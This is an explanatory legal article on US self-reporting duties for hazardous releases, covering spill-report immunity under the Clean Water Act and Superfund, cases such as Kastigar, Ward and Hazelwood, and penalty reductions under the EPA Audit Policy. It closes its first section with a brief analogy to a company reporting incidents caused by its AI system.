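# Use immunity and penalty reductions for prompt self-reporting of hazardous releases

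## Why operators delay reporting a release, and the legal protections on offer

Self-reporting laws for hazardous releases require the operator of a ship, pipeline or plant to tell the authorities immediately when oil or a dangerous chemical escapes. The report can expose the person who makes it to punishment, so legislatures and regulators often add a safe harbor, a rule that shields a party from some legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. The main US examples are a limit on using a spill report as evidence in a criminal trial and reduced fines for companies that disclose and correct their own violations. US law also penalizes failure to report.

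Governments cannot watch all the water themselves, so they rely on operators to report releases. *Water Act's Oil Spill Notification Rule Survives Constitutional Challenges* (1976), a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, put the number of navigable waters in the United States at 26,000, not counting the coastal sea, far more than federal staff could patrol. Once oil is in the water, it is hard to trace to its source and does more harm the longer it stays.

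### The supervisor's choice

Suppose the night-shift supervisor at a riverside tank farm sees a rainbow film spreading from an outfall at two in the morning. He suspects it comes from a drain valve his own crew left open. A town draws its drinking water a mile and a half downstream. He can call the authorities now, or shut the valve and hope the current carries the film away before daylight.

If he makes the call, a prosecutor could charge him personally. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution*, a first negligent discharge carries up to a year in prison and fines of $2,500 to $25,000 a day, and a knowing one up to three years. Civil fines can fall on the person in charge as well as on the owner. The company may face the cleanup bill and lawsuits from people downstream, and it may dismiss him, either for the valve or for bringing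 in the inspectors. Much of this may never happen, and in one case from 1975, civil fines averaged $521 for each of 19 admitted violations. But he doesn't yet know how large the leak is, so he can't judge how much he is risking by calling.

Delays in reporting a release mostly harm people other than the operator. In January 2014, a tank at Freedom Industries in Charleston, West Virginia, leaked a coal-cleaning chemical into the Elk River about 1.5 miles upstream of a water company's intake. That evening, the water company told roughly 300,000 residents not to use their tap water (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2018). Insurance Journal (2014) reported that state inspectors had come to the site because neighbors complained of a licorice smell, and that an executive dismissed their concern until they asked to see the tanks. Freedom Industries also could not immediately describe the chemical's characteristics,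 which delayed warnings about the drinking water, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2016), an industrial hygiene association's summary of the board's findings.

Freedom Industries filed for bankruptcy eight days after the spill. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of press coverage, a judge later fined it $900,000 and called the sentence symbolic because the company would probably never pay. Bankruptcy did not protect the plant manager, who pleaded guilty under the Clean Water Act, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Final Freedom Industries Defendants Plead Guilty* (2015). He received a fine and probation.

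Fear of punishment explains only some delays. When an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010, the control center missed the spill for over 17 hours, nearly 14 of them after someone first reported an odor to local emergency services. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, blamed poor training among other failures. About 843,000 gallons escaped, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB adopted its report. Immunity would not have shortened those 17 hours, because nobody in the control room knew there was anything to report. The Tyee (2012) found that Enbridge then made its formal call more than two hours after the control center learned of the spill. In the meantime, supervisors discussed by telephone that a state agency already knew about the spill, although the company had not reported it. Legal protection might have changed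 behavior during that second delay if fear caused it, but confusion is at least as good an explanation.

### The duty to report

*Oil and hazardous substance liability*, a section of the Clean Water Act in the U.S. Code, requires the person in charge of a vessel or facility to notify the government immediately after learning of a harmful oil discharge.

A visible sheen on the water is enough to make an oil spill "harmful", according to EPA's *When are You Required to Report an Oil Spill*, so the supervisor need not estimate gallons before calling. A passer-by who notices the sheen has no duty to report it, though EPA encourages anyone to call. For listed chemicals, the duty begins when a release reaches the reportable quantity set for that substance.

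In *United States v. Carr* (1989), the Second Circuit held that the "person in charge" who must report a release need not be senior. Even a low-ranking employee has the duty if he was in charge and in a position to detect, prevent and abate the release. Carr was a maintenance foreman at Fort Drum, an army camp in New York, who had workers throw old paint cans into a pond. They told him the cans were leaking. Two weeks later he had one of them bury the cans, and another worker told a brother-in-law who was a Defense Department agent. The jury convicted Carr on only two of 43 counts, both for failing to report, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. The case arose under CERCLA, the federal law on chemical releases, but Congress had copied that law's reporting duty from the oil statute. A company can also be a person in charge, as the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Mobil Oil Corp*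 (1972). EPA's *Person in charge for CERCLA release reporting* leaves it to management to designate who reports. After *Carr*, a supervisor would be unwise to assume that a colleague's designation excuses him from reporting.

Courts have read the requirement to report "immediately" strictly. One appeals court held that 15 hours was too long. In another case, a pipeline at a Kennecott Copper plant in Arizona broke on a Friday night in 1973 and released 173,800 gallons of diesel oil. On Saturday morning, supervisors saw no oil in the nearby river, though one of them smelled it. They found patches the size of a handprint on Sunday and reported the spill on Monday afternoon. The court held that they should have reported it on Saturday, which means that a strong suspicion can trigger the duty to report. The expectation is stricter for chemical releases. EPA's *Definition of Immediate for EPCRA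 and CERCLA Release Notification* cites legislative history under which a delay should not ordinarily exceed 15 minutes.

An operator can report a release simply by calling the National Response Center, a federal line that Coast Guard personnel answer around the clock, according to EPA (2014). Failing to report is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, compared with one year for a first negligent spill.

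### The privilege against self-incrimination

A law that threatens people with prison unless they report their own possible crimes raises a problem under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. The privilege against self-incrimination lets a person withhold information that he reasonably believes prosecutors could use against him or use to find other evidence. It covers only criminal matters. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an Oklahoma oil operator reported his own spill and then received a $500 civil fine. He argued that using the required report to support the fine violated the privilege, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the fine was not a criminal penalty. The privilege also belongs only to individuals, not corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court refused to let a company president withhold corporate records because they might incriminate him personally,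 although he was the sole shareholder of one of the two companies involved.

The government can usually compel information despite the privilege by granting immunity, which means giving up the power to use that information against the person who provides it. How much it must give up is harder to determine for spill reports than for courtroom testimony. The 1976 comment compared spill reports to hit-and-run laws, which require a driver to stop and leave a name after an accident. The Supreme Court had upheld California's hit-and-run law in 1971, largely because its purpose was not criminal and it did not single out people already suspected of crime. By that reasoning, the duty to report a spill would probably be upheld even without immunity. The argument is persuasive for a notice that gives only the time and place of a spill, but weaker for a full account that identifies who caused it.

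### What each protection would do for him

Suppose the supervisor calls to say his crew left the valve open. Inspectors come because of the call and find a log with his initials beside the valve. A co-worker had emailed the state a photograph of the valve before he called. The call, the log and the photograph are all evidence.

Use immunity prevents prosecutors from using a person's own report of a release as evidence against him, but they can still build a case on other evidence, such as a log or a photograph. The Clean Water Act now gives individuals this kind of protection, with an exception for false statements.

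Derivative-use immunity also excludes evidence that investigators found by following up the report, including the log. The leading case, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), concerned grand jury witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held that use and derivative-use immunity together protect a witness as much as the privilege against self-incrimination does, so the government may compel testimony in exchange for them. The witnesses had objected that nobody could trace all the subtle ways testimony helps an investigator. The Court responded by requiring the prosecution to prove that its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the compelled testimony. Here the date on the co-worker's email would prove that. Without the email, the prosecutor might have no usable evidence, since almost everything inspectors find at a site after a call results from the call. When nobody else noticed the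 spill, derivative-use immunity can therefore protect the operator almost as fully as immunity from prosecution would.

Transactional immunity bars prosecution for the reported event, whatever the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transactional Immunity Distinguished* contrasts it with use immunity. *Kastigar* settled that the Constitution does not require protection this broad. Transactional immunity would give a supervisor the strongest reason to report a release, but it would also encourage recklessness, because an operator could escape prosecution by reporting first.

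All three bind prosecutors in criminal cases but do not limit the regulator's fines. Under penalty mitigation, the regulator reduces a fine because the violator disclosed and corrected the violation. The trial judge in *Ward* did something roughly similar when he halved the $500 fine, partly because he thought Ward had been diligent in cleaning up. Such reductions mostly benefit the company. They help the supervisor only if the regulator would have fined him as well.

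Confidentiality restricts who may see the report or learn who made it, whereas spill law tends to require disclosure. If the tank had held a listed chemical, the company would have had to submit a detailed written follow-up, which state and local bodies must make public, according to EPA's *EPCRA Emergency Release Notifications*. A non-use clause goes further than confidentiality by barring the use of information given for safety purposes for other stated purposes, such as enforcement or litigation. Unlike use immunity, it can restrain the regulator and the neighbor's lawyer, but only for the purposes it lists.

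The table takes each protection alone and assumes that ordinary evidence rules would otherwise admit all three items.

| Protection | What a prosecutor could still do | What a regulator could still do | What an injured neighbor could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use immunity | Charge him on the log and photograph | Fine him or the company, relying on the call | Sue, relying on the call |
| Derivative-use immunity | Charge him on the photograph | Fine, relying on the call and log | Sue, relying on the call and log |
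| Transactional immunity | Charge him only for something else, such as lying in the report | Fine in full | Sue |
| Penalty mitigation | Charge him on all the evidence | Collect a smaller fine | Sue for full damages |
| Confidentiality | Charge him, if the agency may share the report with prosecutors | Fine, relying on the report it holds | Sue on what she can learn elsewhere |
| Non-use clause covering enforcement and lawsuits | Charge him on evidence other than the report | Fine on evidence other than the report | Sue on evidence other than the report |

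The neighbor can sue in every row. A supervisor or company whose main worry is damages gets little from any of the immunities.

### Mandatory reports and voluntary disclosures

The supervisor's call is a mandatory report, backed by the threat of prison. If the company's own auditors discover overdue tank inspections a month later, and the company tells EPA although no rule requires it to, that disclosure is voluntary. The privilege against self-incrimination does not apply to a voluntary disclosure, so there is no constitutional reason to offer immunity. The government offers a lower fine instead, in EPA's case under an Audit Policy with nine conditions.

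Use immunity and penalty reductions are easy to confuse, but they offer different protection. The Clean Water Act's immunity covers a notification "received pursuant to" the reporting duty, so a manager who volunteers a confession about inspections cannot count on immunity for it. A promise of lower fines for the company does not keep a supervisor's statements out of his own criminal trial.

### From a river to an AI incident

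A company that discovers its AI system has done damage in several countries is in a position similar to the supervisor's. It may be the first to know, others need to hear quickly, and the report may be the best evidence against it. But the spill protections depend on a single legal system. *Kastigar* drew on an earlier case in which New York and New Jersey had given witnesses immunity, but the witnesses still feared federal charges. The Supreme Court could bar federal prosecutors from using the testimony or anything derived from it because one constitution bound everyone involved. No court has that power over the world's governments, so one government's promise of protection would not stop another from prosecuting, fining or suing over the same report. The reporter might also be a government, which would have no criminal trial to fear but other reasons to keep quiet. Could an international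 agreement provide the missing protection, and would companies and governments trust it enough to report?

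## Use immunity for spill notices in the Clean Water Act

The Water Quality Improvement Act of 1970 first gave immunity to people who report oil spills. Two years later, Congress reused the sentence granting that immunity in what is now section 311(b)(5) of the Clean Water Act. Congress shortened the sentence in August 1990, about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and commentators soon disagreed about how much protection was left.

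### What the sentence covers

The immunity depends on the provision just before it in the U.S. Code, which requires the person in charge to report a spill. Kennecott Copper was prosecuted for reporting a diesel spill late and argued that this duty was unconstitutionally vague. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and affirmed the company's conviction, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States v. Kennecott Copper Corporation* (1975).

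Immunity covers only a notification "received pursuant to" this duty, so it does not cover a report made for another reason. For example, the Act's definition of a discharge excludes releases that comply with a permit and some intermittent releases identified in a permit or permit application. An operator who reports one of these releases because his permit requires it has no immunity under this section.

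The sentence protects "any such natural person", which refers back to the person in charge. A deckhand who opened the wrong valve and phones the Coast Guard on his own initiative has no duty to report under the section, and he may well have no immunity. The broad reading of "in charge" in *Carr*, the Fort Drum case, extends the duty to some low-ranking employees, but it also protects them, because a foreman who has the duty to report also has the immunity.

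Prosecutors may not use the notice "in any criminal case". The Fifth Circuit read those words literally in 1972 and applied the immunity to charges under a different statute, the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which makes it a crime to discharge refuse into navigable waters. Alaska's courts later treated the federal immunity as binding on state prosecutors too. This has mattered more since 1990, because the federal agency that receives a notice must now immediately pass it on to any state the spill may affect.

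The only exception is for perjury and false statements. If the tank-farm supervisor calls in the spill and lies about where it came from, prosecutors can use the call to prosecute him for lying. The general immunity statute for federal witnesses, at issue in *Kastigar*, also has an exception for prosecuting a witness who disobeys the order to testify. Section 311(b)(5) has no matching exception for late reports. If a captain is charged with reporting nine hours late, the section, read literally, would bar the prosecutor from using the report to show when it arrived. A court would probably avoid that result by holding that a late notice was never "received pursuant to" a duty to notify immediately. A late reporter would then lose the immunity altogether.

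### The 1990 changes and the Superfund rule

Congress changed the immunity in two ways, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It inserted "natural" before "person", which excluded companies. It also struck the words "or information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", which had extended the immunity to evidence that investigators found by following up the report. Both changes apply to incidents after August 18, 1990. The section of the Oil Pollution Act that made these changes also raised the maximum prison term for failing to report.

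Congress did not make these changes in CERCLA, the chemical-release law usually called Superfund. Section 103(b) still has the older, wider wording, and EPA's regulation at 40 CFR 302.7 repeats it.

| | Oil-spill law, 1970 to August 1990 | Clean Water Act since August 1990 | Superfund, section 103(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases covered | Oil, and from 1972 hazardous substances | Oil and hazardous substances | Listed chemicals, but not petroleum |
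| What prosecutors may not use | The notice and information they obtain by exploiting it | The notice | The notice and information they obtain by exploiting it |
| Whom the immunity protects | Any person in charge, which courts read to include companies | Natural persons in charge | Any person in charge |
| Exceptions | Perjury and false statements | Perjury and false statements | Perjury and false statements |

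Someone who reports a leak of a listed solvent therefore has better protection than someone who reports a crude oil spill. This difference is hard to explain on principle. It most likely arose because Congress was rewriting the oil-spill statute after an oil spill and left Superfund unchanged.

If the solvent reaches a river, both laws apply, and one call to the National Response Center satisfies both. The caller could then claim Superfund's wider protection, even though the Clean Water Act gives the same call only narrower protection. A prosecutor might argue that the evidence came from the call as a Clean Water Act notice, but Alaska's appeal courts rejected a similar attempt to treat one report as two when the state prosecuted the captain of the Exxon Valdez.

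### Companies and their own reports

A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress had no constitutional reason to give companies immunity. In the early 1970s the government argued that Congress had not given it to them, and prosecuted Mobil Oil under the 1899 Act using only the report the company had been required to make. The Fifth Circuit found that a company can be a "person in charge" and therefore has the immunity that goes with the duty to report. It pointed to the statutory definition of a person, which includes corporations, and to the purpose of the duty, which was to discover spills in time to limit the damage. According to a law review note, *Immunity Through Reporting Oil Spills* (Paul, 1995), the court added that Congress could give companies more protection than the Constitution requires. Mobil's spill was small, and the court thought that such spills might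 go undetected if nobody had to report them.

Other prosecutions depended on the ruling. In *United States v. Reynolds Metals Company* (1973), a federal court in Texas suspended the company's sentence until the Fifth Circuit decided Mobil's case.

The government tried again in Ohio after coal tar from a Republic Steel plant spilled into the Mahoning River on August 7, 1972. The company notified the Coast Guard, and a federal prosecutor charged it under the 1899 Act. He acknowledged that his only evidence was the notice and what investigators had learned by following it up. The trial judge suppressed that evidence and dismissed the case. On appeal, the government argued that Congress had meant the immunity for supervisors who might otherwise hesitate to report a spill, and that extending it to companies would in effect repeal the 1899 Act.

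In *United States of America v. Republic Steel Corporation* (1974), the Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments. The government could still prosecute the company using any evidence that did not come from its report, so the 1899 Act remained in force. The court reasoned that without immunity, a company would have less incentive to report a spill, and a reason to keep quiet if the spill would be hard to trace later. The court also noted that Congress had amended the law since *Mobil Oil* without changing the wording, and took this as a sign of acceptance. That inference is weak because the amendments became law on October 18, 1972, less than three months after the *Mobil Oil* decision, and Congress may not have noticed the case. When Congress changed the wording in 1990, it adopted the government's position.

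The government and the court had different people in mind as the one who decides whether to report a spill. At a tank farm at night the supervisor decides, while at a refinery with written spill procedures and a lawyer on call, the decision is closer to being the company's. Their interests have conflicted since 1990, because prosecutors cannot use the supervisor's report against him but can use it against his employer, who has some power over whether he makes it. The Clean Water Act separately protects employees who blow the whistle, but that helps the supervisor only after he has decided to report.

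### Civil fines

The immunity covers only criminal cases, so a regulator can still use a spill report to fine whoever filed it. Spillers challenged this, arguing that the civil penalty was really a criminal one. *Water Act's Oil Spill Notification Rule Survives Constitutional Challenges*, a 1976 comment, described a split among district courts on that question.

In August 1976, the Fifth Circuit considered in two consolidated cases how far the immunity extends when a corporation's agent reports a spill to the Coast Guard as the law requires (Gee, 1976). The court held that it does not extend to civil penalties, which the government can collect without proving fault. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States v. Le Beouf Bros. Towing Co* (1976), the court also classed the government's suit to take the barges under the 1899 Act as a civil proceeding. The immunity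 therefore did not prevent a towing company that reported a spill from losing its barges. The Fourth Circuit also allowed civil penalties based on a company's own report, in *United States v. Allied Towing Corp.* (1978).

When Ward, the Oklahoma oil operator, challenged his $500 fine, the Tenth Circuit held that the penalty was punitive enough to trigger the privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one in *United States v. Ward*.

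1. *What did Congress intend?* Congress had called the sanction a civil penalty and placed it directly after the criminal penalty for failing to report. The Court took this as good evidence that Congress knew the difference and meant the label.
2. *Was the penalty so punitive, in purpose or effect, that the label could not stand?* The Court would accept only "the clearest proof" of that. It used a list of seven factors from an earlier case, including whether the sanction requires a guilty mind and whether the same conduct is already a crime. Only one factor helped Ward. The 1899 Act already made such discharges a crime, but the Court gave this little weight because Congress had enacted the two laws seventy years apart.
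3. *Could a civil penalty still be criminal enough for the privilege against self-incrimination?* In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the Court had applied the privilege to a forfeiture that was civil in form. It now distinguished that case. The forfeiture in *Boyd* bore no relation to any damage done to society, whereas a spill fine resembled ordinary civil damages. The owners in *Boyd* had also risked handing evidence to prosecutors for a later criminal trial. Ward ran no such risk, the Court said, because section 311(b)(5) protected him.

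For that last point the Court quoted the immunity as it then stood, including the words on information obtained by exploiting the notice. Ten years later Congress deleted those words and raised the fines. The old maximum was $5,000 for each offense. The U.S. Code now lets an agency assess up to $125,000 for a continuing violation, before adjustments for inflation, and a court can impose more. A spiller today could fairly argue that two of the reasons for *Ward* are weaker than they were, but would probably still lose, because the statute still labels the penalty civil and very few penalties have met the "clearest proof" standard.

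### Captain Hazelwood's radio call

The best-known dispute over derived evidence arose under the old wording. The Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, and spilled eleven million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, smelled the crude oil and confirmed the leak from the control room gauges. He ran the engines for about fifteen minutes. Paul reports that Hazelwood's lawyers later said he was holding the ship on the reef to keep it from capsizing, while the Coast Guard believed he was trying to get it off. Some twenty minutes after the grounding, he radioed the Coast Guard. According to the transcript in the Alaska Supreme Court's opinion, *State of Alaska v. Hazelwood* (1993), he reported that the ship was hard aground off the reef and "evidently leaking some oil".

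Alaska charged Hazelwood with several crimes, including operating a vessel while intoxicated and negligent discharge of oil. He asked the trial court to dismiss the case because all the evidence came directly or indirectly from his call. The state effectively conceded this. Investigators had boarded the ship in response to the call. When one of them asked what had caused the grounding, Hazelwood replied, "You're looking at it." They also tested his blood for alcohol.

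Under *Kastigar*, Alaska needed a source wholly independent of the immunized report, and it claimed that Hazelwood's report of the grounding was one. A separate law on marine casualties required him to report the grounding and offered no immunity. On this theory, his words about leaking oil were immune, but prosecutors could use the rest of the same transmission.

The state's other argument was inevitable discovery, which lets prosecutors use tainted evidence if they would have found it lawfully anyway. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). In that case, police questioned a murder suspect without his lawyer, and he led them to a child's body. Two hundred volunteers were already searching for it, and one team had come within two and a half miles. The Court allowed the evidence because the searchers would have found the body without him.

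*State of Alaska vs. Joseph Hazelwood* (1989) records a December 1989 hearing at which the state argued that the Coast Guard would have responded to the grounding even if nobody on the ship had called. The evidence for this was thin. The Coast Guard employee on watch testified that he would probably have radioed the next inbound tanker or asked a pilot boat to look, but called his answer "pure speculation". Judge Johnstone nevertheless found that the Coast Guard would have discovered the ship by 12:45 a.m., less than half an hour after the actual call. He accepted both of the state's arguments and excluded only the words about the leak.

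In March 1990 a jury acquitted Hazelwood of the other charges and convicted him of negligent discharge, a misdemeanor. The court gave him a suspended jail sentence and ordered him to do 1,000 hours of community service on the cleanup and pay $50,000.

The Alaska Court of Appeals reversed the conviction in July 1992 in *Hazelwood v. State*. It refused to treat one half of a radio message as independent of the other half. Hazelwood's lawyers had warned that if the halves were separated, no tanker captain would ever have immunity, since nearly every tanker spill is also a marine casualty. The court also rejected the inevitable discovery argument. It reasoned that the state had gained its evidence by promising immunity and should not be free to break that promise because it turned out to have been unnecessary. In the court's view, any exception to the immunity should come from Congress.

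The Alaska Supreme Court agreed about the radio message. A spill report is of little use for cleanup unless it includes the location, so the federal duty must cover the location too. The Oil Pollution Act later added "significant harm to the environment" to the list of marine casualties that a ship must report. The two duties now overlap even more, and splitting the message would leave the immunity with almost nothing to cover.

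The Alaska Supreme Court, however, reversed on inevitable discovery. Following *Nix*, it held that excluding evidence should not leave prosecutors worse off than if the immunity had never existed. It was not worried that captains would stop reporting spills, because Congress had also made it a crime not to report them.

Justice Compton dissented on this point. He reasoned that in a case like *Nix*, the police have already broken the law before trial, and a court can weigh how far to penalize them. With immunized statements, in his view, there is no past misconduct to weigh, because nobody does anything wrong until prosecutors use the evidence in court. He also observed that, unlike in *Nix*, nobody was searching for anything before Hazelwood called. Even if investigators would have reached the ship on their own, nothing showed that they would have asked him the same questions or received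 the same answers. The majority replied that it had not ruled on any particular piece of evidence.

Compton's argument was more persuasive about Hazelwood's statements than about the ship. Compton thought it too obvious for comment that someone would have discovered the wreck. At dawn the ship would have been in the same place, surrounded by oil, whatever Hazelwood did. But what a captain tells an investigator depends on who asks and when, and perhaps on how shaken the captain is.

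The remaining appeals concerned how careless a captain must be to commit the crime. *Mens Rea in Alaska* recounts that the Alaska Supreme Court affirmed the conviction under the ordinary civil standard of negligence. That decision, *State v. Hazelwood* (1997), came more than eight years after the radio call.

The 1993 ruling has limits as a precedent because it is a state court's reading of a federal statute, and of words that Congress had already deleted. But Paul cites decisions from the Sixth and Eighth Circuits that also applied inevitable discovery to immunized testimony. Federal courts disagree about whether a search must already be under way for the doctrine to apply. By Paul's count, most of the circuits that had considered the question required one. Under that stricter version, Hazelwood would have had a good chance of winning.

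### What immunity is worth when someone would find the spill anyway

The trial judge ruled that Hazelwood's immunity excluded only a few words of a radio transmission from the evidence the jury heard. Prosecutors could prove without those words that the tanker had run aground on Bligh Reef. For a spill of that size, inevitable discovery leaves the reporter with very little protection, and it is fair to ask whether anything is lost as a result.

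One argument is that withholding immunity for evidence that prosecutors can show would have been found anyway does not discourage reporting. A captain who expects the Coast Guard to find him within the hour will report with or without immunity, because he gains nothing by keeping quiet and silence is a further crime. A supervisor whose film of oil will be gone by daylight is more tempted to say nothing, but he keeps his immunity if he reports, because prosecutors could not show that anyone would have found the evidence.

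That seems right for the extreme cases. For spills in between, it assumes that the reporter knows which kind he has. He must decide within minutes what would happen if he didn't call, a question that may later take a judge years to settle. The size of the leak at the time of the call is a poor guide. According to Paul, the Exxon Valdez had lost 138,000 barrels three hours after the grounding and was losing 20,000 more every hour. Paul doubts that courts could ever sort spills consistently into large and small.

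The standard of proof makes the problem worse, because prosecutors have to establish inevitable discovery only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that someone will trace the oil to his valve. If he says nothing, he has a 40 percent chance of getting away with it. If he calls, a court that shares his estimate could treat discovery as inevitable and admit everything the inspectors found. He would have given up that 40 percent chance and gained only protection for his own words and safety from the separate charge for failing to report.

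The inevitable discovery doctrine also takes little account of time. A court asks whether investigators would have obtained the evidence, and the evidence may be just as good six hours later. But a six-hour delay could mean that a town downstream doesn't close its waterworks intake before the oil arrives. An early report is therefore valuable to the public even when everyone would eventually notice the spill, but the reporter gets no credit for it under the doctrine.

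Paul proposes amending the Act so that prosecutors could use evidence about a reported spill only if they showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that they had discovered the discharge through a source that already existed. Someone reporting a spill could then rely on being protected unless someone else already knew about it. The amendment would also have made it very hard to convict Hazelwood.

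Use immunity still has one benefit when a spill is too large to go undiscovered. After a ship runs aground, perhaps only the captain knows what order he gave and why. If he explains this in his notice, prosecutors cannot use the explanation against him. But under the current wording, his answers to an investigator an hour later are arguably no longer part of the "notification", so they may not be protected. A well-advised captain would therefore report the location, the substance and the likely quantity, and then stop talking. That is enough information to start a cleanup, but it gives investigators little help in preventing the next spill.

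### The case for and against the 1990 changes

The Oil Pollution Act passed 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House, according to EPA's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990), an internal memo with summaries of the bill. The summaries focus on liability, cleanup funds and double hulls for tankers. Paul found no discussion of the immunity in the legislative history. Congress may have been responding to Hazelwood's attempt to claim immunity, but it cannot have been responding to the Court of Appeals decision that threw out his conviction, which came two years later.

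There are reasonable arguments for ending immunity for companies and for derived evidence. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so the government was granting them immunity for information it could simply demand. They are also better placed than a night-shift supervisor to weigh the fine for not reporting against the fine for the spill. Protecting derived evidence can make a polluter who reports promptly almost impossible to punish, however reckless he was. Republic Steel escaped punishment this way because the government had no evidence except the notice and what followed from it.

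The main argument against the deletion of section 311(b)(5)'s protection for derived evidence is constitutional. In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), the Supreme Court struck down an immunity statute that kept out a witness's own testimony but let prosecutors use evidence derived from it. The current text of section 311(b)(5) looks much the same. Paul argues that because courts presume Congress acts constitutionally, they should treat the deleted protection as still in force. He acknowledges that other commentators read the deletion as removing it.

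His argument reads words back into the statute after Congress struck them out, which is a stretch. It also assumes that the privilege against self-incrimination covers spill notices. If the hit-and-run decision means that the privilege does not cover a bare notice, Congress could offer as little immunity for one as it liked. Someone who made a fuller report could still ask a court to exclude the derived evidence under the Fifth Amendment, whatever the statute provides.

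The deletion may also have weakened the duty to report. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a gambler's conviction for failing to register and pay a gambling tax, because registering would have incriminated him. A supervisor on trial for failing to report a spill could try the same defense. Before 1990, prosecutors could easily answer that the immunity was as broad as the privilege, so he had nothing to fear from reporting. Now they have to argue that the privilege does not apply to spill notices at all, though they may well win that argument.

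Excluding companies is the easier of the two changes to defend, although the Sixth Circuit's concern about untraceable spills still applies. Removing the protection for derived evidence seems to do more harm than good. Prosecutors can already rely on inevitable discovery when a spill is large and obvious, as Alaska did. The removal therefore matters most for small spills that nobody else would have noticed, which are the ones the government most needs people to report.

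Congress could have made one change without the other. Alaska's spill regulation, which Paul quotes as it stood in 1993, protected only natural persons but also barred prosecutors from using information "directly obtained" by exploiting the report.

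## Penalty reductions under the EPA Audit Policy

A company that reports its own oil spill has had no immunity under the Clean Water Act since 1990, but it may get a smaller fine. EPA waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. It first offered these terms in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) and revised them in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). The revised Audit Policy covers every federal environmental law that EPA administers. It works best for violations that auditors find in a company's files, and a spill does not fit its conditions well.

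### The two parts of a fine

An EPA civil fine has two parts. The economic-benefit penalty recovers what the violator gained by not complying, such as the money it saved by skipping an inspection. The gravity-based penalty is the rest, and it punishes the violator according to how serious the violation was. The Audit Policy reduces only the gravity-based penalty.

EPA gave two reasons for keeping the economic-benefit part of the penalty. First, a company that expects to hand over what it saved by delaying compliance has less reason to delay, much as a taxpayer who expects to pay interest has less reason to pay late. Second, letting violators keep those savings would help them undercut competitors who had paid to comply on time. EPA may waive this part of the penalty when the amount is insignificant. EPA (2021) adds in its frequently asked questions that many of its penalty policies set a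 minimum amount below which it does not routinely collect.

### The nine conditions

EPA waives the whole gravity-based penalty if a company meets nine conditions.

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, meaning documented efforts to prevent and catch violations. EPA wants companies to build such systems because they also prevent later violations.
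2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring, sampling or auditing that a law, permit or settlement already required. Presumably EPA sees no point in rewarding a discovery it had already ordered.
3. It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law requires it. Early notice gives EPA a chance to respond and is evidence of good faith. The clock starts when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't stop it by keeping bad news from its lawyers.
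4. It found and disclosed the violation before a regulator or an outsider would probably have identified it. An inspection, a notice of a lawsuit, a letter of complaint from a citizens' group or a whistleblower's report can each end the opportunity. EPA wants companies to take the initiative, not wait for signs of trouble.
5. It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days, repaired any harm and certified the correction in writing. The certificate makes the company publicly accountable.
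6. It agreed in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence. Otherwise EPA might soon have to forgive the same failure again.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five. A company that ignored an earlier warning should not get a second waiver.
8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, and did not present a possible imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment. EPA considers such events too consequential for leniency. This condition also excludes violations of an order or settlement, because companies would have little reason to obey one if they could break it for free.
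9. The company cooperates and gives EPA the information it needs to judge the other conditions. Hiding or destroying evidence disqualifies it.

A company that meets every condition except the first, systematic discovery, gets 75 percent off the gravity-based penalty. EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the other eight conditions, provided it acted in good faith and adopts a systematic approach to preventing a recurrence. A company doesn't qualify for this protection from prosecution if its senior managers were consciously involved in the violation.

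### One fine, three outcomes

Suppose a company's auditors find that staff at a tank farm skipped two years of required tank inspections, though nothing has spilled. The company saved $20,000 by skipping the inspections, and EPA would ordinarily add $80,000 to the penalty for the seriousness of the violation (both figures are invented).

If the company discloses on day 10 and completes the inspections by day 45, it can meet all nine conditions. EPA then waives the $80,000, and the company pays the $20,000. If there was no audit and a mechanic found the blank inspection log by chance, the company did not find the violation systematically, so even with the same response it also pays a quarter of the $80,000. If it discloses on day 30, it has missed the deadline and owes both amounts in full, unless EPA gives it some credit for good faith under its ordinary penalty rules.

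| Outcome | Gravity-based penalty | Economic-benefit penalty | Total fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full relief | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 75 percent relief | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| No relief | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The policy is worth less to a company that saved a lot of money by breaking the law, because full relief does not cover those savings. If a company saved $400,000 by never building a containment wall, full relief would cut a $480,000 fine by only a sixth. Failing to phone the authorities about a spill saves a company almost nothing, so full relief could remove nearly the whole fine for that violation.

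### Which parts of a spill case can qualify

A spill that an operator has to report can still meet the condition on voluntary discovery, because EPA applies the word "voluntary" to how the company found the violation, not to whether it had to report it. The tank-farm supervisor discovered his spill voluntarily because he happened to see it. If sampling required by the site's discharge permit had revealed the oil, the company would generally get no relief.

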